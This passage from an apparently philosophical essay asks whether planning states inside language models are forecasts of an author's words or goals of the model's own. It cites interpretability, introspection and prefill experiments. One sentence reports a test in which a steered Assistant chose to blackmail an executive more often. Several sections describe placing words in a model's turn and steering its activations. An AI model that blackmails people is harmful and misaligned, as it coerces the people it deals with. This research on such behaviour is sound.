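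The comparison doesn't refute the goal reading, however, because an intention can fail and still be an intention. Someone whose keyboard has come unplugged has the same intentions as before, although nothing they type appears on the screen. Their state is an intention partly because of what they would do on noticing the problem, so a plan state's effects at the line break can't show by themselves whether it resembles the typist's intention.

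### How people may plan off-line

People also predict plans that they don't carry out. According to the simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed in 1986 and Alvin Goldman developed, they often do this with the same mental processes they use for their own plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates the theory with chess. To predict an opponent's next move, a player imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, decides what to do on that basis, and attributes the decision to the opponent.

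In *Folk Psychology*, Stich and Nichols (1992) describe the mechanism this requires. Normally, a person's beliefs and desires feed into a decision-making system, which passes its decision on to be carried out. To predict what someone else will do, the person feeds in pretend beliefs and desires and disconnects the decision-making system from the systems that control action, so that it runs "off-line". Stich and Nichols quote Gordon, who writes that the decision "isn't actually executed but rather ends up as an anticipation" of the other person's behavior.

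In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a man called Frank is standing outside the Central Café and wants a beer, so he decides to go in and does. Someone elsewhere who imagines being in Frank's position also decides to go in, but stays put. If the simulation theory is right, the two decisions have similar content and come from the same kind of mechanism. Frank's decision is real and the other is imagined largely because only Frank's is connected to action.

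That would be a close human parallel to a network that uses the same states for reading and writing. The theory is controversial, though. According to its main rival, people predict each other with a largely unconscious theory of how minds work, and Stich and Nichols find none of Gordon's or Goldman's arguments against that view convincing. Heal pointed out that people might also have a second mechanism, which follows the same rules as the one for real decisions but handles only imagined ones. This is less likely in a language model, because one network both reads and writes, although different parts of it could still specialise.

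When a model writes, nothing seems to disconnect its prediction from action, so pretending may be a better comparison than predicting. In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, Nichols and Stich discuss an account of pretend play that they call on-line simulation and find in a short passage by Gordon and John Barker. A child takes on the imaginary belief that a lump of mud is a pie, works out what to do, and does it. This is close to the simulator view of language models, in which the network works out what a character would do and the system then writes it.

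Nichols and Stich think the account fails for people. A child who has just had lunch will still pretend to eat a mud pie, so hunger can't be the motive. A hungry child doesn't really swallow the mud. One adult in their study, pretending there was a burglar in the basement, touched the 9 and 1 keys on a telephone without pressing them. Others pretended to be a dead cat, which has no desires to simulate.

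Their own theory puts imagined events in a separate workspace, the Possible World Box, where the mind can reason about them as usual without coming to believe them. The pretender uses this workspace to work out what would happen if the mud were a pie, then acts from a real desire to behave in a way that resembles those events. So on this theory the pretender has a goal, which is to act out the scene rather than to eat the pie.

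Marks and colleagues compare language models to actors or authors. If Nichols and Stich are right about people, the comparison suggests a goal of this second kind, since actors want to give a performance. On the forecast reading, a model doesn't need such a goal. A person acts out a character because of a desire to pretend, whereas a model's predictions become text because the program writes them down. The woman with the telephone departed from what a frightened householder would do, for a reason of her own that the householder wouldn't have had. Similarly, evidence that a model has a comparable goal might be that it departs from its best prediction of a character for reasons the character doesn't have.

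### What could cut a forecast off from the output

The most obvious candidate for an off-line switch is the program around the network, which *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) calls the harness. It passes the user's messages to the model and outputs the model's tokens. The harness discards the network's predictions while the network processes the user's message, and records them during the Assistant's turn. It stops when that turn ends, so the user normally doesn't see the model's prediction of what the user will say next.

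That forecast could still affect the Assistant's answer, just as a chess player's forecast of the opponent's reply affects the player's own move. In this one respect, a chat resembles Gordon's account. But the harness switches all predictions on or off together, from outside the model. Gordon's switch is inside the person and is more selective, so a chess player can keep the opponent's expected move off-line while making a move.

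At the line break of the carrot couplet, the state for "rabbit" is active, but the next word is "His". The network has to output a prediction of the next token, so the "rabbit" state must influence that prediction without "rabbit" itself being the output. Timing therefore does part of what a cut-off does in off-line prediction, which is to keep a predicted move from being carried out. But the state still helps to produce "rabbit" several words later, while an off-line prediction of someone else's move would never help to produce that move.

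An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a real cut-off. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 to write a given sentence while thinking about something unrelated, or while not thinking about it. The model represented the unrelated concept more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. The difference usually appeared in the second half of the network's layers and shrank near the output. So the model could keep a concept active for the length of a sentence and largely keep it out of the final layers.

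The researchers suspect that this ability uses mechanisms similar to those the model would use to *speak* about the concept. If they are right, this would resemble the simulation theory's picture, in which one mechanism can end in two ways. But a concept that the model represents internally on request need not be a plan at all. In a better test, the model would predict the rhyme another character is about to use while writing a line that must not contain it.

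### Whether the model marks whose plan it is

A system without a cut-off might still distinguish its own plans from those it predicts for an author by labelling them. Off-line prediction in people also needs a label. In Nichols and Stich's version, a special mechanism turns the finished decision into a belief about what a particular person will decide.

The most detailed evidence about such labels in a language model concerns emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They found a direction for each emotion by averaging the model's activations over its stories. Steering along these directions changed what the model did. In a test where the Assistant could blackmail an executive, for instance, steering toward "desperate" made blackmail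 more common and steering toward "calm" made it less common.

They then looked at eight messages in which the user's mood differed from the mood expected in the reply, such as one from a user who has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. They measured the emotions at the end of the message and again at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The values at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with the emotional tone of the reply's first 20 tokens, compared with 0.59 for the values at the end of the message. The model thus represents something like a plan for the reply's tone at the colon, distinct from its estimate of how the user feels.

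For a closer look at whose emotion the model was representing, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and varied the two speakers' emotions independently. This gave them four directions for every emotion, depending on whose emotion it was and whose turn it was:

| | During the human's turn | During the Assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | present speaker | other speaker |
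| Assistant's emotion | other speaker | present speaker |

The two "present speaker" directions were very similar to each other, and so were the two "other speaker" directions. But the present-speaker direction for an emotion was almost at right angles to the other-speaker direction for the same emotion, so the model represents them almost independently. The researchers found the same pattern when they renamed the human and the Assistant "Person 1" and "Person 2", or presented the dialogue as a story.

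The model tracks whose emotion is whose relative to the current turn. The labels work like "I" and "you" in a play, which refer to different people each time the speaker changes.

The labels are also somewhat imprecise. The other-speaker directions seem to partly represent how the present speaker might react. In one test, the user reported feeling great after taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. The direction for "terrified" rose during the user's message, although the user expressed no fear. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation rather than its representation of the user's mood.

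If planned words work the same way, a model would represent "rabbit" differently depending on whether it expects the rhyme from the present speaker or the other one. Sofroniew and colleagues studied only emotions, so this is a guess. Researchers could test it with a poem in which two characters write alternate lines. The planning features that Hanna and Ameisen found seem to represent just the word, which casts some doubt on the idea, but a separate feature active at the same time could still represent which speaker will say it.

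Plans also have to last, but the emotion directions mostly follow whatever emotion matters for the next few words and don't keep a steady record of how a character feels. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such a record by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed, hid or didn't mention their emotions. It identified hidden emotions 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, and the researchers suspect it had learned quirks of its training dialogues. They suggest that the model may keep any lasting emotional state implicitly in earlier parts of the text and look it up when necessary. Many open models seem to handle rhymes this way, looking back to the word at the end of the first line.

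Even a clear result for plans would leave the main question open. The label "present speaker" applies to the user during the user's turn, though the model didn't write those words, and to Person 1 in a story. It could distinguish the speaking character's plan from the listening character's, but not from a plan of the system's own. A good predictor of dialogue would need the label whether or not it had plans of its own.

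Two other studies look for a mark that distinguishes the model's own words from other text. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* compares the same text in an Assistant message, a User message and a System message, which carries a developer's instructions, so that only the heading differs. It describes a "self-index", a direction in the activations that marks a message as the model's own and that the model can read later. It also introduces a game in which the right move depends on who wrote the message, although the model is never asked who wrote it.

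*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which a post-trained model read conversations whose Assistant turns were written either by the model itself or by another model, always under the same heading. The researchers examined how the model represented its own entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token. These representations were nearly unrelated between the two kinds of conversation, so the model distinguishes, in some form, its own text from another model's. However, many of the representations had no causal effect.

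Ortega and colleagues mention a human system with a similar job. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the senses, so that people don't mistake their own movement for something happening to them. This may be why people can't tickle themselves. The copy goes out with the command, whereas the self-index and the entropy representations concern text already in the model's context. They might therefore give the model information about who wrote the first line of a couplet, but not about whose plan the rhyme for the second line is.

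## What happens when the text departs from the plan

A plan state represents text that doesn't exist yet, so whether it is a forecast or a goal, the text that follows may not match it. The two readings predict different behaviour when that happens, so an obvious test is to insert a word the plan doesn't allow for and see what the model writes next.

### The shopping list and the detective's record

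Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, described a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man buys margarine, but his list and the detective's record both have "butter" on them. The detective's record is wrong, and he can correct it by crossing out the word. The shopper's mistake was in what he bought, not in his list, so crossing out "butter" there wouldn't correct it.

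According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the shopping list stands for practical thought, which includes people's knowledge of what they are intentionally doing, and the detective's list stands for thought about how things are. The two lists can contain the same words, so nobody could tell them apart by reading them. Similarly, nobody could tell from a feature for "accountant" alone whether it is a prediction of what an author intends or a goal of the model's own.

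Anscombe thought that a theory of the difference between making a prediction and expressing an intention needed more than an intuitive sense of it. One of her tests was whether the question "Why?" applies. It makes sense to ask for somebody's reasons if they say "I'm going to the bank", but not if they say "I'm going to sneeze". This test is little help with a chatbot, which could give reasons for its choice of words even if it were only predicting what the Assistant would say.

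The philosopher Michael Smith turned Anscombe's contrast into a claim about how beliefs and desires tend to behave, which Sobel and Copp (2001) quote and criticise in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. For example, when a road looks wet to someone, a belief that it is dry tends to disappear, whereas a desire that it be dry tends to persist and disposes the person to make it dry. Smith calls this rough, but it describes a difference that an experiment could look for.

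Sobel and Copp object that the definition fails however the "perception" is understood. If it is a belief that $p$ is false, Smith has explained belief in terms of belief. If it is only an appearance, beliefs often survive it. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot, dry road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Some desires, on the other hand, don't survive the perception that $p$ is false. Sue, who switches teams whenever hers starts to lose, supports the 49ers, an American football team. She really does want them to win, but the desire disappears once they are losing.

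One reply is that direction of fit concerns what ought to happen. The driver ought to give up the belief if the road is wet, but Sue makes no error if she goes on wanting a losing team to win. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) defends an account of this type. Sobel and Copp had already argued against such accounts. They think a belief ought to respond to evidence because it is a belief, so the "ought" can't be what makes it a belief.

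For plan states, a more modest reply to the charge of circularity is enough. The charge only applies to someone who is trying to define belief, and Sobel and Copp mention another philosopher, Lloyd Humberstone, who didn't think Smith was trying to. An experimenter who already knows roughly what forecasts and goals are can treat Smith's tendencies as symptoms of them. The counterexamples still matter, because symptoms can mislead. A plan state that disappears after an unexpected word might be a goal like Sue's, and one that survives might be a forecast by a system that discounts the word, as the driver discounts the puddle. A slip in a text, such as a typing error, is like the false puddle.

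### Forcing the wrong article

Suppose a model has read "Someone who handles financial records is" and has a plan state for "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen changed plans like this one and observed whether the model produced "a" or "an". An experimenter could also do the reverse by writing "a" where the model expected "an" and observing the plan.

A predictor that works one word at a time should drop "accountant" and continue with a noun that can follow "a", such as "bookkeeper". A system that aims at "accountant" should keep the word and insert another before it to repair the sentence, as in "a qualified accountant". This looks like the contrast Smith describes between a belief that is abandoned and a desire that persists and is pursued another way.

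However, people who intend to write "accountant" also make such repairs, and a good predictor of those people will predict them. Similarly, if the detective has read the shopping list, he will expect the man with the margarine to go back for butter, even though the detective doesn't care which one the man buys.

The earlier forecast, with 0.6 for "accountant", 0.1 for "auditor" and 0.3 for "bookkeeper", shows how much repair a forecaster can produce. Suppose that authors put an adjective before the noun one time in five, instead of never, and that the adjective always takes "a". Then

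$$p(\text{accountant} \mid \text{text}, \text{a}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 1} \approx 0.27$$

Even without a goal, the system would write something like "a qualified accountant" in 27% of runs. It would make this kind of repair more often if its initial forecast were more confident. With starting probabilities of 0.95 for "accountant" and 0.05 for "bookkeeper", it would do so in 79% of runs.

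A forecaster might also suspect that the author didn't choose the "a". If so, the "a" is no evidence about which noun the author had in mind, and the probability of "accountant" stays at 60%. Ortega and colleagues write this case as $\text{do}(a)$. The network has no direct signal of who supplied the word, but if it had given "a" a very low probability, it could treat the word as a sign of interference.

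| How the system treats the forced "a" | Runs that still reach "accountant" |
|---|---|
| Considers only nouns that can come directly after "a" | 0% |
| Forecasts an author who chose "a" freely | 27% |
| Forecasts an author who did not choose "a" | 60% |
| Forecasts an author determined to write "accountant" | nearly 100% |
| Aims at "accountant" itself | nearly 100% |

Even a model that brought the sentence back to the plan every time might not have a goal of its own, because it would do the same if it were predicting an author determined to follow that plan.

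### What would tell a goal from a forecast

It would help to know how much the departure weakens the plan. In the example, "a" is five times as likely from an author who has "bookkeeper" in mind as from one who has "accountant" in mind. After seeing "a", a forecaster should divide the odds on "accountant" over "bookkeeper" by five, whatever the starting odds. Researchers could estimate this factor from human writing. If a model's odds regularly fell by much less, something other than good forecasting would be keeping "accountant" likely.

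A plan that persists after the text departs from it might be a goal, but it might also be a stubborn forecast. Sobel and Copp describe Fred, who is sure that it won't rain. He stays sure even when he sees enormous black clouds approaching and agrees that it looks like rain. Fred is a poor forecaster, but he isn't trying to prevent rain.

A better test would make the plan conflict with what the author wants. Imagine a transcript of a game in which two players take turns extending a sentence. Ann writes "Someone who handles financial records is", hoping to reach "accountant". Ben, who wins if she fails, adds "a". The model then continues Ben's turn. If it is predicting what Ben intends, it should write "bookkeeper" or something equally unhelpful to Ann. If "accountant" is the model's own goal, it has a reason to write "qualified accountant", although Ben wouldn't.

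We would expect a forecaster to make repairs only on Ann's turns, and frequent repairs on Ben's turns would be hard to explain as a prediction of Ben. Finding no repairs on Ben's turns would not be decisive, because a defender of the goal reading could say that the system has goals only when it writes as the Assistant, or that it had already adopted Ben's goal when his turn began. The test would then have to look at something that the Assistant's intentions can't explain, such as an event outside the Assistant's control.

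### A topic that the model did not choose

*From Simulation to Enaction* comes closer to the forced article, but with whole topics. The researchers gave the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", 50 times each. The post-trained model's choices were much more concentrated on a few topics than the base model's. The researchers interpret this as the model committing to a topic before it writes its first token.

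They then put the opening of an answer in the model's turn, such as "Haggis is", and let it continue. For comparison, they used the same opening after a request that had asked for haggis. The post-trained model was less certain about its next tokens when it had not been going to write about haggis. This held in all eight cases, averaged over roughly the next 300 tokens. The base model showed the opposite pattern. The researchers suggest that it had not been going to write about any particular food, so the opening narrowed its options.

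The measurement shows a loss of confidence, but not whether the model tried to return to its own choice. A model trying to do so might have written "Haggis is interesting, but I prefer sushi", and the researchers did not measure how often anything like that happened. A forecaster would also lose confidence after a surprise. The forecast reading can explain both results if the post-trained model makes a narrow forecast of what the Assistant will discuss and the base model makes a broad one.

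The same study also found a general link between surprise and uncertainty. The surprise of a token is $S = -\log p(\text{token})$, so an unlikely token has a high surprise. The entropy $H$ is the average surprise that the model should expect from the next token. The researchers took a text, added one token that was more or less likely, and measured how much the entropy changed for the token after it. The change roughly followed a straight line:

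$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a \, \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

A token that is more surprising than expected makes the model less certain about what follows. The slope $a$, which measures the strength of this effect, was similar in the base model and the post-trained model. The intercept $\beta$, which is the change in uncertainty after a token exactly as surprising as expected, did differ. It was close to zero for ordinary web text but strongly negative when the post-trained model was about to answer in a chat, so the model became more certain there even after such a token. The researchers also found directions in the activations that represent surprise, and steering along them raised or lowered the entropy of the model's predictions.

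The base model also registers surprises, so a system can register that the text has gone wrong without having a goal. Registering a surprise helps the model predict what comes next, because a writer who has just done something unexpected has become harder to predict.

### Words placed in the model's turn

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model compares its words with an earlier plan. Lindsey gave Claude models a sentence, such as "The train arrived precisely on schedule", and asked what word they thought about when they read it. Lindsey then filled in the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The models usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

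Lindsey then repeated the test with steering. To find a direction for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. When Lindsey added this direction while the model read the sentence, before "bread" appeared in its turn, the model often changed its answer, accepting the word as intended and making up a reason for it. In one example it called its own reason bizarre and backed away from it.

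The full experiment used 50 random pairs of sentences and words. Another Claude model judged each reply, and Lindsey calculated an "apology rate", the share of replies in which the model disowned the word. There were three conditions:

- no steering
- steering towards the word that Lindsey had placed in the model's turn
- steering towards an unrelated word

In Claude Opus 4.1, steering towards the matching word significantly reduced the apology rate, but only when applied to a range of layers around the middle of the network. Steering at the same strengths after the word had appeared, on the question about whether it was an accident, did not have a similar effect. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case the steering had overwritten it.

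Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest reductions among the Claude models, with smaller ones in many of the others. These comparisons use the best layer and steering strength for each model, so they show how large the effect can be rather than how large it usually is. The measure also leans toward counting replies as acceptance, because a reply that first accepts the word and later backs away from it does not count as an apology.

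A model could decide whether "bread" was an accident by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said, or by using what it had computed before the word appeared. Steering worked only on the earlier tokens, so the model's answer apparently depends on a stored state as well as on the words in the conversation.

On the goal reading, this state is an intention. Without steering, the model intended to say something like "station", but "bread" appeared instead. With steering, it intended to say "bread", so the word seemed like its own. In both cases, the model judges whether the word is right by checking it against the state, as a shopper checks the basket against the list.

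The forecast reading explains the result just as easily. Suppose a character in a play hears a sentence about a train and answers "bread", and another character asks whether he meant to say that. Someone reading the play will expect him to apologize, or to say that he meant it if an earlier scene showed him thinking about bread. The reader has a record of what the character was likely to say, but no intention to say "bread". Similarly, a detective who knows the shopping list can tell that the margarine is the shopper's mistake.

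Lindsey's explanation of the mechanism fits either reading. Lindsey describes the stored computations as the model's earlier predictions of the next token, and says that in the Assistant's case they are its "intentions", because "the Assistant's predictions are what gets sampled". But sampling would also produce text from a mere prediction of what an author intends.

*Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, an essay about such experiments, supports the forecast reading. It points out that if a model detects an anomaly in its processing, the anomaly might concern its conception of the author and not the model itself. It also offers a simple explanation of how models can describe their own tendencies correctly. A base model writing dialogue for Spider-Man can make him act bravely and say that he values courage. Both come from what the model knows about Spider-Man, so it doesn't have to examine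 itself. In the bread experiment, steering might likewise have changed the model's picture of what the Assistant had in mind, and the Assistant's later answer might have followed from that picture.

The steering also may not have created a plan to *say* "bread". It plausibly did, since Lindsey took the direction from a moment when the model was about to talk about bread. But the model was asked what word came to mind, and adding "bread" to its activations while it was reading may have put bread in its mind without creating a plan to say anything. In that case, it would be right to accept the word. Asking the model to write a sentence that leads up to a particular last word would separate planning to use a word from only thinking of it.

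*From Simulation to Enaction* reports a similar comparison in Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers told the model there was an even chance that somebody else had written the start of its answer, and asked for a verdict at the end. When an opening like "Haggis is" followed an open request, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 in five of the domains, including food and sport. The researchers then replaced the model's stored activations for the open request with those for a specific one, such as a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four of these domains and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements. The reverse change could make the model judge that topics it had chosen itself were prefilled.

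The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, so the model seems to make the comparison when it gives a verdict. This comparison also seems separate from the link between surprise and uncertainty. When the researchers transferred only the part of the change that lay along the directions for surprise and entropy, the verdict stayed the same.

The researchers describe the activations they replaced as the model's stored intent. But those activations came from a request that mentions haggis, so they must also carry information about what the user asked for. An answer about haggis looks less suspicious when the user seems to have asked about haggis, whatever the model intended.

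In both experiments, the model disowned the text only after being asked about it. Models can also repair text without being asked. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*) inserted reasoning against one of Claude Opus 4.5's harmless preferences into its turn. The model moved back toward its usual answer in 48.6% of cases, often without identifying the text as foreign. This is like the "a qualified accountant" example, but with an opinion, and the same difficulty applies. If the Assistant reliably prefers one thing, a good predictor of the Assistant will expect it to return to that preference.

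### Desires and strong expectations

Some writers on AI alignment doubt that there is a sharp line between beliefs and desires. Their example is a robot that shakes hands. It starts with an expectation of how the handshake will go, and a single setting controls how much it updates that expectation when it takes somebody's hand. If the setting is low, the robot sticks to its expectation and grips forcefully, and if it is high, the robot adapts completely to the other person and grips weakly. On this view, the setting determines the direction of fit, and a state can lie anywhere between a belief and a desire.

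The robot is less like a person with a desire than it first appears. The setting controls only whether the expectation persists, which is half of Smith's description. The other half, the tendency to bring something about, presumably comes from the motors that move the hand towards whatever the robot expects. Fred also refuses to update his expectation, but it has no effect on the weather. A language model's predictions do have an effect, like the robot's, because a program turns them into text.

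The same view holds that base models have no strong convictions and mostly adjust to the text they read, although this is less clear once they have to predict text they wrote themselves. Chat models seem different because they resist certain topics and keep returning to a particular style. One could describe this resistance as a desire that the Assistant avoid a topic, or as a strong prior (an expectation held in advance) that the Assistant avoids it. Under this proposal, the two descriptions mean the same thing.

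A single reply can't settle whether a chat model is predicting what the Assistant will say or pursuing a goal of its own. Suppose that the model gives a probability of 0.001 to the Assistant swearing. That number is consistent with the model expecting the Assistant not to swear and with the model wanting it not to, because one can rewrite any preference over next words as a prior. The two descriptions imply different behavior when the circumstances change.

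More evidence about the author can help distinguish a prediction from a goal. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant in a conversation is the kind that never swears. An experimenter then puts sentences with swearing in its turns, each ten times as likely to come from an Assistant that swears. After three sentences the odds are even, and after five they are 100 to 1 that the Assistant swears. A forecaster should now predict more swearing. A desire not to swear has no reason to fade at that rate, and could even lead to an apology and a change of tone. However, a forecaster that starts out expecting the Assistant to regret having sworn would also predict the apology. We can always add such expectations to the prior, but each one makes it a more detailed description of a character who has the desire.

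The other change is to have the model write someone else's words. If it only predicts that the Assistant won't swear, a sailor in a story should swear as usual, whereas a desire to keep the whole text free of swearing would affect the sailor too. The sailor wouldn't reveal a desire that concerns only the Assistant, so to test for that, the experimenter could have the model write the user's messages. Some users try to get a chatbot to swear, and a model that only predicts should write such requests about as often as real users would make them in the same conversation. A model that wanted the Assistant not to swear would have a reason to write fewer of them, because the Assistant would then have fewer occasions to swear.

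## Whether plan states commit a model as intentions commit people

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that deciding to do something commits a person to it, which makes an intention a different kind of state from a desire or a belief. If plan states commit a model in the same way, they are harder to describe as mere forecasts.

Suppose Maya wants to have lunch with a friend on Friday and also wants to leave town that morning. She can have both desires without making a mistake. But once she intends to have lunch, she has settled what she will do, and she won't reconsider unless something new comes up. Her intentions also have to be consistent with each other, so this one rules out planning a morning flight. And she has to work out how to carry it out, such as which restaurant to book.

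A prediction about her own actions would commit Maya much less than an intention would. She may think there is a 70% chance that she will have lunch and a 30% chance that she will leave town, but she can't intend the two in those proportions. If she learns that most people in her position end up cancelling, she should lower her forecast, but if she intends to go, the same news is a reason to set a reminder. Predicting that she will be late also doesn't make her look for ways to be late.

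### Two candidates for intentions

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, compared states inside language models with human intentions in a paper called *Intention-like representations in language models?* Williams took five properties of intentions from the philosophical literature, relying heavily on Bratman for two of them, commitment and planning. The abstract, which appears in PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams*, describes the result as mixed. Williams went through the reasons in an interview, the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*

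One candidate is the output feature, which makes a model more likely to produce particular words. Williams's main example is the "rabbit" feature in the carrot couplet. The other candidate is the function vector, which Eric Todd and colleagues found by studying tasks that a model picks up from examples. Given "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a model can continue with "down" without being asked for opposites.

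Todd and colleagues wanted to know what carries the task from the examples to the answer. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, they identified the attention heads with the largest causal effect on the task, averaged each head's output over many examples, and added up the averages:

$$v_{\text{task}} = \sum_{h \in H} \bar{a}_h$$

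Here $H$ is the set of heads and $\bar{a}_h$ is the average output of head $h$ on that task. Averaging removes what is specific to each example and leaves what the examples share. When the researchers added the vector for opposites while a model processed the single word "common", the model produced "rare". They also found vectors for translating English into Spanish and for naming a country's capital.

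A function vector could just as easily be a forecast as an intention to carry out a task. A reader who sees "rich, poor, young, old" infers that the author is listing opposites and expects the next pair to be opposites too. In Andreas's account of authorship, the vector could represent the author's intention $I$, which the model has inferred from the examples.

### Comparing the candidates with intentions

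| Property | Example in a person | Williams's verdict on the two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | Intending to put beer in the fridge, as opposed to believing it is there | Some evidence, depending on what "function" means |
| Distality | Intending to retire in one's sixties | Fairly strong case, but perhaps only over short distances |
| Abstraction | Intending to get a well-paid job of whatever kind | Fairly strong case |
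| Commitment | Choosing one holiday out of several attractive ones | The weakest point |
| Planning | Buying tickets because one intends to travel | Fairly strong case, mainly for output features |

Williams distinguishes two senses of "function" in "directive function". In the weaker sense, a state has the function of producing an output if that is its causal role in the system. Both candidates qualify, but so does a reader's guess at a covered line, if the reader has to write the line out one word at a time. In the stronger sense, the system must also have the state because it produces that output, as animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Whether a plan state qualifies in this sense depends on how training produced it. Friedman and Duede report that Williams finds it plausible that both candidates do in some models.

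Williams also points out that a model writes nothing while it processes a prompt, so a state active during that time may only describe the text. But models store their activations for the prompt and use them when they write, so a state that arises during reading can still direct the words that follow, as the "rabbit" state at the line break did.

Distality is how far into the future an intention reaches. Friedman and Duede mention evidence that both candidates can concern content at least ten tokens later, which is a much shorter reach than that of a person's intentions about retirement. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measured how far ahead a model's activations reach. They trained small models on an artificial grammar and on a path-finding task, in which the model is given a list of connections between numbered points and outputs a route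 from a fixed start to a fixed goal.

They used further networks to compress the activations into short codes, then calculated the mutual information between pairs of codes. This measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(X; Y) = \sum_{x,\, y} p(x, y) \, \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

If the codes are unrelated, knowing $x$ does not change the probability of $y$, so the logarithm and the information are both zero. Here $X$ summarised the model's activations on the prompt, and $Y$ summarised the state from which it produced a particular later token.

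In the grammar task, there was only about a fifth as much information about a token ten places further on as about the first token. In the shorter path-finding problems, however, which have two points between the start and the goal, the prompt's activations held more information about the second point than about the first. The researchers compare this to a person working backwards from the goal. How far ahead a model plans seems to depend on what the task requires.

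There is also evidence that a model's plans can be abstract. The vector for opposites doesn't specify the answer, and a model can represent a rhyme in "-ight" without having picked a word. But forecasts can also be long-range and vague, as when someone predicts some rain next month, so neither how far ahead a plan reaches nor how abstract it is favours reading it as a goal rather than a prediction.

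Planning looks more promising. In the couplet, features for the sound of the rhyme activated "rabbit" and "habit". Williams suggests that finishing on a rhyme may be an end here, and the words the means to it. But this may also be an ordinary inference, since a reader who expects a rhyme for "grab it" will think of both words too, without trying to produce either. The filtering that Bratman describes would be stronger evidence, because an intention to end on "rabbit" should rule out an intention to end on "habit", but both words were active at once.

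### Rival rhymes

Williams doubts that plan states involve commitment mainly because the candidates for the last word are active in parallel, and all of them seem to influence both the words in between and the ending. The output is also random, so a model might end the line with "rabbit" in seven runs out of ten and with another word in the rest. Williams suspects that the problem is deep, because language models always have many features active at once, and for their tasks it may be enough for each feature to push the output in some direction.

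The randomness is the weaker half of the argument. Lindsey and colleagues removed it by taking the most likely token at every step, and the rival rhymes were still present. People can also commit fully to a choice they make at random, as Maya could if she tossed a coin to choose between lunch and leaving town.

Rival words that keep affecting the line are a more serious obstacle, but the evidence that they do so is partly indirect. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit", so "habit" was available to take over. This result doesn't show how much "habit" affected the line while "rabbit" was strong. A more direct test would be to suppress only "habit" and check whether the words leading up to "rabbit" change.

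A forecast, by contrast, should be spread over all the candidates the evidence leaves open. Suppose that six in ten poets who wrote the carrot line would end the couplet with "rabbit" and the other four with "habit". A good forecast is then 60% "rabbit" and 40% "habit", even if every poet had firmly chosen a word before starting the line, because the forecaster doesn't know which word a given poet chose. So if a plan state is a forecast, it can be uncommitted even when the author it predicts is committed.

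The difference between intending a word and predicting it should be visible partway through the line. After "His hunger was", the line could still end in "rabbit" or "habit". A poet who has chosen "rabbit" can stop considering "habit", but a forecaster has no reason to rule it out until the words make it less likely. If a model dropped rival candidates while the text was still compatible with them, something other than evidence would have ruled them out. A narrow distribution alone wouldn't show this, because a confident forecast is narrow too.

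The model can't take back a word once it is in the text, so the text itself helps settle what comes next. After "like a starving", "habit" is hardly possible. This is firmer than a human intention, which a person can reconsider, but only the words already written are fixed, while an intention settles what a person will do later.

Even if rival rhymes show that a plan state isn't an intention, it could still be a goal. Bratman describes someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The player knows the games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets. The player aims at both to improve the chance of hitting one, but can't rationally intend to hit both. In the same way, a model could have "rabbit" and "habit" as competing aims. The lack of commitment fits the forecast reading, but it rules out only the version of the goal reading that requires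 a goal to be an intention.

Williams has since argued for a more favourable conclusion about artistic intentions. In a paper on whether AI models can be artists, listed on PhilPeople, Williams and five colleagues distinguish three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for being the author of an artwork, and argue that all three may arise in at least some generative models.

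### Correct answers that the model does not give

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also looked for rivals in their path-finding task. Each problem had two correct routes and a decoy, and none of the routes shared any intermediate points. For problems that a model had solved, the researchers asked whether its activations on the prompt held more information about the correct route it had not used than about the decoy:

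$$R = \frac{I(Z_{\text{prompt}}; Z_{\text{unused}})}{I(Z_{\text{prompt}}; Z_{\text{decoy}})}$$

A ratio above 1 means they did. The researchers tested models trained to predict the next token, which is the usual method, and models trained to predict several tokens at once.

| Training | Short routes: ratio | Short routes: accuracy | Long routes: ratio | Long routes: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
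| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

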